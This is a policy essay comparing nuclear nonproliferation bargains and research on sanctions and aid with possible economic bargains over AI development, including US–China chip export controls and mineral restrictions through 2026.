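Iran and six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted nuclear sanctions, which allowed Iran to sell oil freely and recover money frozen abroad.

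The inspections were the most thorough of the six cases. The IAEA monitored uranium from the mine to the centrifuge and could ask to visit undeclared sites. It repeatedly found Iran within the main limits, except that Iran's stock of heavy water slightly exceeded its limit twice in 2016. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed all American sanctions by November. He complained that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and regional conduct.

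Presidents are tempted to abandon commitments made by the other party, according to a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal had worried more about an Iranian breach. They included a snapback rule that let any party restore UN sanctions without a vote that Russia or China could veto. If Washington broke the deal, Iran's only recourse was to stop complying. After Washington withdrew, Britain, France and Germany tried to replace some of the lost trade by setting up a payment company, INSTEX, which completed only one transaction before they closed it. Private firms valued the American market more than the Iranian one, so European governments could not deliver what they had promised.

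Even before 2018, Iran had complained that banks stayed away because they feared the remaining American sanctions. Miller (2019) recommends that governments provide sanctions relief promptly, clarify which business is legal and use export credits to encourage it. These steps would have made the benefit more tangible to Iran, but they could not have bound the next president.

Iran waited about a year and then exceeded the limits one by one. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA later estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms at that level in mid-June 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the United States joined in nine days later. Inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. Britain, France and Germany then triggered snapback, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections.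 The bargain had produced roughly three and a half years of verified limits. The sanctions that replaced it did Iran more harm but were less effective at restraining its enrichment.

### Which explanation fits

| Case | Security relationship with the main sender | What happened to the economic terms | Nuclear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | Protected by the sender | Threats repeated until obeyed | No bomb, after several breaches |
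| Pakistan | Partner against the Soviet Union, no guarantee against India | Waived, enforced, then waived again | Tests in 1998 |
| North Korea | Enemy | Oil delivered, reactors late | Plutonium frozen for eight years, test in 2006 |
| Ukraine | Assurances without enforcement | Mostly delivered | All warheads removed |
| Libya | Enemy, then a limited reconciliation | Delivered | Programme removed |
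| Iran | Enemy | Withdrawn by the sender | Limits kept until 2019, then 60% enrichment |

Economic dependence only partly explains why states give in to nuclear pressure. South Korea gave in with $249 million in credits at stake, while Pakistan took more than ten times as much and continued its weapons program. This comparison somewhat understates the influence of conditional aid, since Washington gave Pakistan the money mainly for its help in Afghanistan and chose not to enforce the nuclear conditions. But if dependence were enough, Pakistan should have given in when Washington cut off the aid in 1990. By then it had a nearly finished deterrent against India, which American aid could not replace.

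American security guarantees probably did much of what loans and licences appeared to do in the two earliest successes, South Korea and Taiwan. Both could give up the bomb and remain under American protection, and they risked losing that protection if they continued. Pakistan had no such choice. In 1984 American officials considered offering to help deter an Indian attack if Pakistan accepted safeguards, but they denied offering it a nuclear umbrella. Taiwan complicates this explanation, because it still did not build a bomb after the United States ended their defence treaty in 1980. It did resume suspicious work, however, and in January 1979 one official had argued that Taiwan need not keep its nuclear promises strictly "and suffer".

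But Libya, Iran and, for a time, North Korea accepted limits without any guarantee. The political scientist Etel Solingen looks for the reason in the target state's domestic politics. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007) she argues that leaders whose political survival depends on exports, foreign investment and growth have strong reasons to avoid a nuclear programme, because it frightens investors and invites sanctions. Leaders who rely on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalism have less to lose and may benefit from confrontation. This would explain why East Asia's exporting states mostly held back, while more closed governments in North Korea and the Middle East pursued the bomb. She presents the pattern as a tendency rather than a rule for every case.

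On this view, an inducement works by strengthening one domestic group against another. American diplomats in Taiwan had the same idea in 1977, when the ambassador recommended helping the "moderates" by giving every consideration to an official who was in Washington to discuss the licence for Taiwan's first power reactor. Iran also fits this view. President Hassan Rouhani won office in 2013 promising economic relief, and the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal discredited those who had argued that a deal would bring that relief.

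Solingen's argument does not easily explain why South Korea and Taiwan started their nuclear programmes. Both governments had already staked their survival on exports by then, and Park pursued the bomb and industrial growth together. Economic openness may better explain why they gave in to pressure than why pressure was needed. India is harder to explain, since it tested in 1998 after several years of opening its economy. A leader's economic interests are also difficult to separate from his fear of an attack when both change at once, as they did in Libya.

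The sender's consistency matters in every case, although it does not explain every outcome. Pakistan learned that the United States would waive a penalty when it had a more urgent priority, and Iran learned that the United States would withdraw a reward from a state that had complied. The United States was also inconsistent towards South Korea, whose programme began because of a troop withdrawal, but it maintained its nuclear demand through four months of refusals.

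Timing may also explain the different outcomes. South Korea had not yet taken delivery of a reprocessing plant when the United States intervened, and Libya had not enriched any significant amount of uranium. By contrast, Pakistan was already building its enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1979. This pattern fits *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014), which finds that sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have not halted those under way.

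Economic terms worked best when a programme was young, someone in the target's government wanted the civilian benefit, and the target did not need the bomb to survive. Between enemies, they delayed programmes by about three to eight years. The senders had hoped for more, but the delays were still a benefit, and delays of that length could be a large benefit for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

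### How far AI resembles the bomb

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on an input that few can make. Advanced chips are hard to produce without Dutch machines or Taiwanese factories, much as South Korea in 1975 could not easily build its own reprocessing plant. But the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors know how much they must not lose track of. No comparable number of chips separates safe AI from dangerous AI, and the number needed for a given capability keeps falling. Nuclear suppliers also mostly acted together, whereas the most important target of a bargain over chips already has suppliers of its own.

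Nuclear bargains also dealt with physical objects that a state no longer had once it handed them over. Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia, and Libya could not easily replace the centrifuges it gave up. A government that handed over a trained AI model could keep a copy on a few drives, and nobody could verify that it hadn't. An AI bargain would therefore have to rely on removing chips or limiting their future use.

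The largest data centres, like reactors, are easy to find because they are big, give off heat and use a lot of power. But the nuclear record suggests that finding large facilities is not enough. North Korea bought enrichment technology while inspectors watched its nuclear site at Yongbyon, and inspectors learned of Taiwan's last breach after an insider defected. AI inspectors would depend even more on defectors and intelligence, because training a model leaves no physical trace.

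The civilian value of nuclear technology helped these bargains because suppliers could offer electricity while withholding most of what a weapons programme needed. South Korea could have American reactors without a reprocessing plant, and North Korea could have light-water reactors in place of its existing ones. The separation was never complete, as the Canadian sale showed, but uranium enriched to 5% for a power station differs measurably from uranium enriched to 90% for a bomb. No such measure separates the civilian and military uses of an AI chip. The closest equivalent to supplying electricity without plutonium is to rent out compute for approved uses and keep the chips.

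AI's civilian value also raises the price of restraint. South Korea did not need reprocessing for its power industry, so it gave up little beyond the weapons option and some pride when it cancelled the plant. A state that slowed its AI development might lose commercial revenue, medical research and military strength, and the payment would have to compensate for all three.

An AI bargain would be harder to keep because it would have to cover more developers, most of them companies. In the nuclear cases, governments negotiated over facilities they owned or closely controlled. Even so, American officials suspected that some Taiwanese scientists continued weapons work despite their leaders' promises. A leader who signed an AI deal would still have to make the companies comply. A determined government could regulate them because there are few at the frontier, but a promise from a president or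 general secretary would be less binding than Chiang's was.

The largest difference is political. Washington could send inspectors into Taiwan because Taiwan depended on American protection. The United States and China don't protect each other, and neither would accept from the other the kind of inspections that Chiang found hard to accept even from an ally. The bargains with South Korea and Taiwan are therefore a better guide to how Washington might bargain with friendly countries that want its chips than to how it might bargain with Beijing.

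The North Korean and Iranian cases are closer to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, since both countries were enemies of the sender and accepted verified limits in return for economic benefits. But they were much weaker than the United States, and they bargained with a state that had no intention of limiting its own arsenal. China would expect the United States to accept limits too. Any economic benefits in an agreement between them would supplement limits on both sides, whereas none of the six bargains required the sender to limit itself.

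## What studies of sanctions and aid have measured

Six nuclear bargains are too few to show how often economic pressure works, so researchers have built datasets covering hundreds of disputes. These range from a dispute over six prisoners to a world war. Because most of them involved sanctions, the evidence about sanctions is much better than the evidence about rewards.

### Why one study found a third and another almost none

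*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) is the source of the best-known success rate for sanctions. Hufbauer and his colleagues wrote 174 case studies of sanctions from the First World War to 2000 and divided them into 204 observations, because some cases had several targets, goals or phases. They judged 70 of the 204 successful, or 34%.

They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its goal and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case in which the sender achieved part of its goal (3) and sanctions made a modest contribution (3) scored 9 and counted as a success. A case in which the sender achieved all of its goal (4) but sanctions contributed little (2) scored 8 and counted as a failure.

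Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the study, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions before the concession, and no other explanation was more credible. Only five of the 40 met all three criteria.

| Pape's reason for rejecting a success | Cases rejected | Successes left |
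|---|---|---|
| Military force, a military threat or a foreign-backed coup decided the outcome | 18 | 22 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | 14 |
| The dispute was commercial | 6 | 8 |
| The evidence does not settle the cause | 3 | 5 |

About half the difference comes from how the two studies treat force. Britain and the UN imposed sanctions on Rhodesia from 1965, and white-minority rule ended in 1979. Hufbauer and his co-authors asked whether sanctions helped, and counted this as a success. Pape asked whether sanctions would have been enough on their own. He credits the guerrillas, because Rhodesia's economy coped with the sanctions for ten years and its government sought terms only after the guerrillas had gained bases in Mozambique and more foreign weapons. Pape's question is more useful for AI bargaining between Washington and Beijing, because neither can realistically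 back its demands with an invasion.

The eight cases without meaningful concessions include Taiwan, which broke its 1976 promise to stop reprocessing. A researcher who scored the final outcome might call it a success, because Taiwan never built a bomb. The six commercial disputes mostly concerned compensation for property a government had seized. Pape excludes them because a government in such a dispute is only deciding which choice will make it richer, whereas a target of sanctions has to decide whether a political aim is worth the economic loss.

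Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. The earlier edition counted Greece's retreat from Bulgaria in 1925 as a success for sanctions, although the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and chosen to threaten a show of naval force instead. But Pape rechecked only the 40 claimed successes, not the failures, so his recount could only lower the total. His figure of less than 5% also comes from dividing the five successes by all 115 cases, including 30 that he thought did not belong in the data. Without those 30, the rate is 6%, or 9% if the three unclear cases count as successes.

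The two sides differ less about hostile states than in their headline figures. In the 2007 data, sanctions succeeded in nine (19%) of the observations where the sender and target were already antagonistic. Seven of those nine successes involved military force or the threat of it. If only the other two are counted as successes, the rate against adversaries falls to about 4%. Hufbauer and colleagues themselves write that sanctions seldom achieve even a modest part of a major goal without force or the threat of it.

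### Friends, small goals and high costs

Success rates varied widely around the 34% average. Senders succeeded 51% of the time when they wanted something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, but about 30% of the time when they wanted to weaken a rival's military or achieve another major policy change. Success also varied with the relations between sender and target before the dispute.

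| Sender's goal | Success with cordial relations | Neutral relations | Antagonistic relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Regime change | 46% | 22% | 15% |
| Weakening the target's military | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Other major policy change | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All cases | 46% | 33% | 19% |

Some of these percentages are based on only a few cases. The 40% for weakening an adversary's military, for instance, includes both world wars. The overall pattern is still plausible, because a friendly state has more trade and aid to lose and worries less that a concession today will weaken it in the next dispute.

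Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its gross national product (GNP), compared with 1.6% for failures. They left Iraq out of these averages as an extreme case. Pape cites Iraq as evidence that economic pain does not produce compliance, since sanctions removed 48% of its GNP for more than five years and its government kept resisting. In his corrected data, he found no significant relationship between economic loss and success. He argues that modern states find substitutes for what they can no longer buy and that nationalism makes people willing to suffer. He also argues that rulers can shift the losses onto groups without power, as in Rhodesia, where black incomes fell while white living standards rose.

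Even Pape expected sanctions to work on minor issues. He wrote in 1997 that an oil boycott could plausibly make Libya surrender the suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. Libya handed them over in 1999, without a full boycott. Hufbauer's team cites the promise to lift existing sanctions as an example of a useful reward.

### Success that imposed sanctions do not reveal

Both studies may underestimate how well economic pressure works because they mostly examine sanctions that a sender imposed. Suppose a sender threatens 100 states, and 80 give way. It sanctions the other 20, and 4 of those give way. A researcher who studies only the imposed sanctions finds 4 successes in 20, or 20%, although 84 of the 100 states did what the sender wanted. This selection effect arises because the states most willing to comply give way when threatened, so the states that are sanctioned are unusually stubborn.

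The researcher would also find a 20% success rate if no state took the threat seriously, all 100 came under sanctions, and 20 gave way. A sender needs to know which situation it is in, because if it gives up sanctions on the grounds that they fail four times out of five, it loses 84 concessions in the first situation and 20 in the second.

The figure of 84% could be too high. If 30 of the 80 states that yielded to the threat had never planned to do what the sender feared, economic pressure changed the behavior of only 54. Pape raises this doubt about two of the five successes he accepts, because he found no evidence that the targets had wanted to act otherwise.

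In *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*, Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) expanded the TIES dataset to study threats as well as sanctions. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of the dataset's 1,412 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. The success rate depends on the definition of success and on how one treats the 388 cases that were still going on or whose outcome the researchers could not determine.

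| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave way, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave way or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender got more of what it wanted than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The same data therefore support success rates from 27% to 56%. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) puts the academic consensus at about 40%, far above Pape's figure. But 48% of the TIES cases are purely trade disputes, which Pape would exclude. Another 71 cases come from one American campaign in the early 2000s to make other countries exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court. A success rate from TIES is weak evidence about national security disputes unless the researcher first removes such cases.

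Of the 576 successes, counting negotiated settlements, 262 (45%) came from threats, before the sender imposed any sanctions. In the invented example, threats produced 80 of the 84 successes (95%). The selection effect appears to be real but smaller than the example implies. It may also work differently from how theorists suppose. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) tested the bargaining theory behind the argument on the TIES data in *Talking to the Hand* and found little support for it.

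The University of Konstanz's *EUSANCT* dataset merges and updates TIES, the Hufbauer data and a third collection. It covers 325 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions by the European Union, the United States and the UN between 1989 and 2015. But newer data cannot settle the disagreement with Pape, because researchers still have to judge how much of an outcome to attribute to sanctions when military force is also involved.

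### States that never start

A state may also comply before anyone threatens it. American law, for example, penalises countries that seek nuclear weapons, and a government that knows this may never seek them. TIES leaves such governments out because its coders count a standing law as a threat only once a state has broken it. Otherwise they would have to record an American threat against almost every country.

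Miller avoided this problem by studying countries from 1950 to 2000 whether or not they had faced sanctions. He found that nonproliferation sanctions deter new programmes but rarely stop existing ones, and he attributes this to a selection effect. In the late 1970s Congress made the penalties credible by writing them into law. Leaders whose countries depended on the United States for trade or protection had the most to lose, so they did not pursue nuclear weapons. Since then, only isolated, inward-looking governments have pursued them, and sanctions hurt those governments least. The sanctions that Washington imposes therefore nearly always fail, even though the policy as a whole works.

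The number of new nuclear weapons programmes fits this account. According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, makes an exception for states that depend on the United States and underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. It argues that a credible threat can stop such a state's programme even when it is already under way, and Taiwan is one of its cases.

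In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Julia Macdonald accepts his main argument but notes that suppliers of nuclear technology also began restricting their exports in the 1970s. This makes it difficult to tell whether states stopped seeking the bomb because they feared sanctions or because they could no longer buy what they needed. Andrew Coe adds that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with Washington to stop the spread of the bomb. Chip controls create the same difficulty in studying AI, since a state without advanced chips may hold back because it fears a penalty or because it has no choice.

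Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, now thinks this kind of deterrence is weakening, because states are learning to insulate their economies from American pressure and no longer trust the United States to keep a bargain. He expects this to matter less for allies such as Japan and South Korea, because the United States has leverage over them as their protector. With adversaries, it depends much more on inflicting economic pain and credibly promising to end it.

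Some evidence also suggests that sanctions deter countries other than the target. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 statistical study of sanctions on parties to armed conflicts, which found that the sanctions modestly reduced the chance that the target, or other countries in a similar position, would enter a different conflict in the next five years. Sanctions may therefore influence other governments even when they fail to change the target's conduct.

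### Why there is no comparable success rate for rewards

The sanctions datasets contain little about inducements. The TIES coders recorded a reward only when they came across evidence of one, in about 3% of the cases they checked. Morgan and colleagues warn that their data cannot be used to study rewards offered outside a sanctions dispute.

In *The Trouble with Carrots* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner examined when governments offer rewards to other states in exchange for concessions. One obstacle is that such deals are hard to make and enforce when no court has authority over both governments. The other is that a government that expects more disputes with the other state does not want to strengthen it or teach it that resistance is rewarded. Drezner therefore expects rewards to be more common between democracies and between states that share international institutions, and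 adversaries to be more likely to try coercion first.

If he is right, a simple count of successful rewards would mislead in the opposite direction from a count of imposed sanctions. Suppose senders offer rewards to 50 friendly states and 10 rivals, and 40 of the friendly states accept and comply but only one rival does. The overall success rate is 68%, but the rate for rivals is 10%. A government that used the first figure to plan an offer to a rival would greatly overestimate its chance of success.

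Drezner's argument also explains why there are so few cases to learn from. He thinks senders are least willing to offer inducements when they expect the rivalry to last, as the United States and China do. But his argument is about how often senders make offers, and a rare offer may still succeed. For example, North Korea's eight-year plutonium freeze began with an offer from an enemy.

### Aid, armies and armed conflict

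More evidence exists on aid, though most of it concerns cuts to aid. In the Hufbauer data, financial sanctions used alone succeeded in 19 of 53 cases, or 36%, compared with 25% for trade restrictions used alone. Most of these financial sanctions were reductions in economic aid. Their targets tended to have weaker economies and closer relations with the sender, which may make them easier to influence by any means. The higher success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that aid cuts work better than trade restrictions.

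Continued aid can have effects the donor did not intend, because money is fungible. Aid for one purpose frees the recipient's own money for another. Suppose a government has a budget of 150 and plans to spend 100 on hospitals and 50 on its army. A donor then gives it 40 for hospitals. The government spends the 40 and 70 of its own money on hospitals, which leaves 80 for the army. Military spending is 30 higher than planned, even though an auditor could trace all the aid to hospitals.

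In *Unintended Consequences: Does Aid Promote Arms Races?* (2007), Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found that some aid ends up in military budgets, and that governments spend more on their armed forces when their neighbours do. Aid to one country can therefore raise military spending in the countries around it. In *The Bottom Billion* (2007), Collier estimates that about 11% of aid leaks into military budgets and that this money pays for around 40% of military spending in Africa.

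These estimates are uncertain because a foreign threat or a civil war can change both a country's aid and its military spending. The effect also seems to depend on the type of government. In *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid* (2013), Daniel Kono and Gabriella Montinola found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to turn development aid into military spending. A donor can reduce the problem by setting a condition on the whole military budget, but few governments would open that budget to inspection in return for a single aid project, such as a hospital.

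Computing power is fungible too. If a donor provides free compute for a national health service, the recipient can move its own chips from hospitals to military research without breaking any rule about the donated compute. The donor would have to monitor all of the country's large data centres to prevent this.

Sharply cutting aid can also be dangerous. Richard Nielsen and four co-authors studied aid from 1981 to 2005 in *Foreign Aid Shocks as a Cause of Violent Armed Conflict* (2011). They defined a shock as a change in aid that fell in the lowest 15% of all changes in their data, and found that such shocks made the start of an armed conflict significantly more likely. They explain this as a commitment problem. When aid falls, the government becomes weaker relative to potential rebels and must promise them a larger share of future resources. The rebels doubt that it will keep the promise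 if the aid returns, so they fight while it is weak.

Donors might also cut aid because they see a war coming, which would produce the same pattern. Nielsen and his co-authors tried to rule this out by comparing countries that lost aid with otherwise similar countries that did not. They still found the pattern, but the comparison cannot account for warnings that donors received in private.

In a later study, *Tracking Underreported Financial Flows* (2017), Austin Strange and colleagues collected data on Chinese finance in Africa and found that sudden withdrawals of Western aid no longer led to conflict where China provided enough alternative funding. Such funding helps the recipient but weakens the original donor's influence, because a government that can replace the lost money has less reason to obey the condition attached to it.

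Given these findings, a threat to cut aid is hard to carry out. A sudden cut may contribute to a war that the sender does not want, unless another donor replaces the aid, in which case the cut may not change the recipient's conduct. The sender can limit the risk of war by reducing aid gradually, but the recipient then keeps more of the benefit after a breach.

### Who could be influenced in AI

No published study appears to have measured whether aid makes a state develop AI more slowly or test it more carefully. Any lessons have to come from other kinds of dispute, where most targets were unlike the leading AI states. The median sender in the Hufbauer data had an economy nearly 105 times the size of the target's, while the American economy is less than twice the size of China's at market exchange rates. Relative size did not predict success in these data, but Hufbauer and colleagues caution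 senders against expecting the same results with very large targets that are strong, stable, hostile and autocratic.

Chip controls do not fit neatly into these statistics either. A chip ban that Washington would never lift in exchange for Chinese restraint is what Pape calls a strategic embargo, not a sanction, and neither his 5% nor the overall 34% measures how well such a ban slows a rival.

Miller's results suggest that economic pressure would be most likely to work on states that have not yet started a frontier AI programme and depend on the sender for trade or protection. The United States and China both started long ago, but a middle power deciding whether to build its own frontier models is more like the states that Miller found Washington could deter. A sender would have to announce the consequences before the programme began.

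Development aid has even less influence over the leading developers. American and Chinese AI companies raise money from investors, customers and their own governments, so no donor can slow them by withholding a grant. Aid could at most affect poorer states that host data centres, supply minerals or electricity, or might join a coalition that sets common rules. Even there its influence is limited. Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent compute, is too rich to depend on aid, and governments like Malaysia's have more to gain from investment and access to chips.

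A coalition might succeed more often than a single sender. In the TIES cases with a known outcome, the target gave way in 51% of disputes with several senders and 31% of disputes with one. Part of this gap may exist because governments join when they expect to succeed. Coalitions may still matter for chip-making tools, which come mainly from three countries, because a target that loses only one supplier can turn to the others. Aid or other benefits that kept a supplier or a transit country in the coalition could therefore affect a rival's AI development, even if the rival would never accept a payment to slow down.

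## Chips, minerals and AI talks between the United States and China

Since 2022 the United States and China have used chips, minerals and tariffs to put pressure on each other. They agreed to a truce in late 2025 and set up a dialogue on the risks of AI in 2026. The public record shows that they have traded economic concessions several times, but not that either country has made a concession in return for the other developing AI more slowly or more carefully.

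### The 2022 controls and China's minerals ban

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the aims as preserving the American lead in chips and AI and slowing China's progress, including in defence and intelligence. The first rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later the department extended the controls to those chips, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has less processing power but fast memory and is best suited to running trained models.

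Washington did not offer to lift these controls in return for anything, so they were closer to what Pape calls a strategic embargo than to a sanction. But at talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on safety to the removal of the controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Until then, American governments had refused to negotiate over export controls on such terms. This is the closest the two countries are known to have come to trading chips for AI safety. Only American officials have described the proposal, and they have not said what China would have done about safety in return.

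In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted 140 more organisations. China retaliated that month by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chip makers, satellite builders and arms manufacturers use these materials. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36% of its mined antimony. American buyers could therefore look elsewhere for antimony, but had almost no other source of new gallium.

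### How pressure led to a truce

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 too. Nvidia said this would cost it $5.5 billion, according to AP's *Nvidia to resume sales of highly desired AI computer chips to China* (2025). The two countries were in a tariff war, and China had responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many high-tech products. American negotiators thought they had solved the rare earths problem in Geneva in May, but they had to negotiate over it again in London in June. By then Washington had also restricted sales of chip-design software.

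After the London talks, Washington lifted the software restriction and China allowed more rare-earth exports. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would license the H20. Hawkins (2025) recalls in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* that American officials had insisted throughout the talks that the H20 was not up for discussion. But Bessent now called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

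Both governments were trading relief from measures they had only just imposed. Chinese companies had been free to buy the H20 in March 2025, so the July decision only restored that access. American companies could again buy some of the rare earths they had been buying before the tariff war.

In August 2025 the US government granted the licences on condition that it receive 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute forbids the Commerce Department to charge for export licences. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20, and Beijing urged companies to avoid it, so offering the chip in return for restraint would probably have been a weak inducement that summer. Beijing was reportedly more interested in getting Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have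 helped Chinese companies make their own AI chips.

The truce followed another round of escalation. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, to apply worldwide. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month and suspended both measures.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised, and none of the promises is about AI. China would suspend its new rare-earth controls, license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, drop its retaliatory tariffs and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028. It would also stop shipping certain chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States would cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points,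 leave some higher tariffs suspended and postpone the subsidiaries rule for a year.

The White House exaggerated when it called the mineral licences a "de facto removal" of China's controls. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), China suspended the clause of its December 2024 notice that generally prohibited exports of the three minerals to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. It kept the clause that prohibits exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. The suspension also had an end date, 27 November 2026, so China could restore the wider ban by letting the suspension lapse.

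Two rivals might find such a truce easier to keep than restraint in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that when one side restricts exports, it loses 3 in sales and the other side loses 10. If both restrict exports, each loses 13. A government that restricts first loses 3 at once and can expect to lose another 10 when its rival retaliates, so it gains nothing unless the threat wins a concession. In the AI race modelled earlier, by contrast, a state that raced alone did better than one that held back. Breaches of a trade truce are also quicker to spot, because importers notice when shipments stop.

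American chip controls do not fit this example, because the US government thinks it gains from slowing China's AI development even if Nvidia loses sales. This may be why the truce covered tariffs, minerals and the subsidiaries rule but left the main chip controls in place.

However, the truce made Washington slower to add new controls. As of July 2026, the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its Entity List, the export blacklist, since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters report that it had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip.

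If that report is right, China used its minerals as economic leverage in this period to get the United States to hold back on export controls. This restraint probably did not slow AI competition, since the companies spared were ones that American officials had flagged as security risks.

### Licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Unlike the July decision on the H20, this decision gave Chinese companies access to a chip that Washington had previously denied them. The announcement came about six weeks after Busan, but neither government has described it as part of the truce.

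The January 2026 rule that put the decision into effect applies only to exports from the United States. Requests to send the same chips to China from other countries still face a presumption of refusal, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so before sending each chip to China, Nvidia has to bring it to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests it and the government collects its 25% as an import duty. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates that duty to 14 January, the day after the Commerce Department issued the rule. Taxing the chips as imports may also avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

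The US government therefore collects $250 million on a shipment worth $1 billion. A state offering an inducement normally gives something up, but here it earns money. In return, the Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers and keep the chips away from military users, while the Chinese government doesn't have to do anything.

In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the department's licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. They cover Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X.

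| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell | 3,444,160 |
| The Commerce Department approved | 879,868 |
| Recorded as shipped by May 2026 | None |
| Shipped by mid-July 2026 | "Very few", according to the official in charge |

The department thus approved about a quarter of what the companies had asked for. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists approvals of about 75,000 chips for Alibaba and about 150,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent, including their subsidiaries. Those three companies account for more than two-fifths of the total. According to Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German news summary, the department refused requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

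If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all the approved chips, the total would have exceeded even the highest estimate of Huawei's output in 2025, about 800,000 chips. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal". Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips by November. The approvals are good evidence of what Washington was willing to sell, but they provide very little evidence of how much computing power China gained.

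Beijing caused much of the gap between approvals and shipments. China at first resisted the H200, then let a few technology companies buy limited quantities while it promoted domestic chips. The delay contributed to a $400 million charge that Nvidia took for unsold H200s in the first half of 2026. An American threat to withdraw the licences would have had little force, because the Chinese government was already holding back most of the purchases.

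The records also show that Washington can learn little about buyers from the ban on military use. Four of the approved buyers are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon added three of them after the Commerce Department had approved their purchases. This suggests that the two departments judged the same buyers differently, though the list does not prohibit exports and being on it does not prove that a company would give its chips to the army.

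### The arguments for refusing and for selling

Supporters of refusing to sell chips to China think chips are the main thing it lacks. Mast told a hearing in January 2026 that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". The experts who testified did not think China was about to take the lead, but Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that they also warned that wider access to American chips could greatly strengthen its AI and armed forces. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block individual sales. Some former officials object that a government that accepts trade concessions or revenue in return for chips is putting a price on national security.

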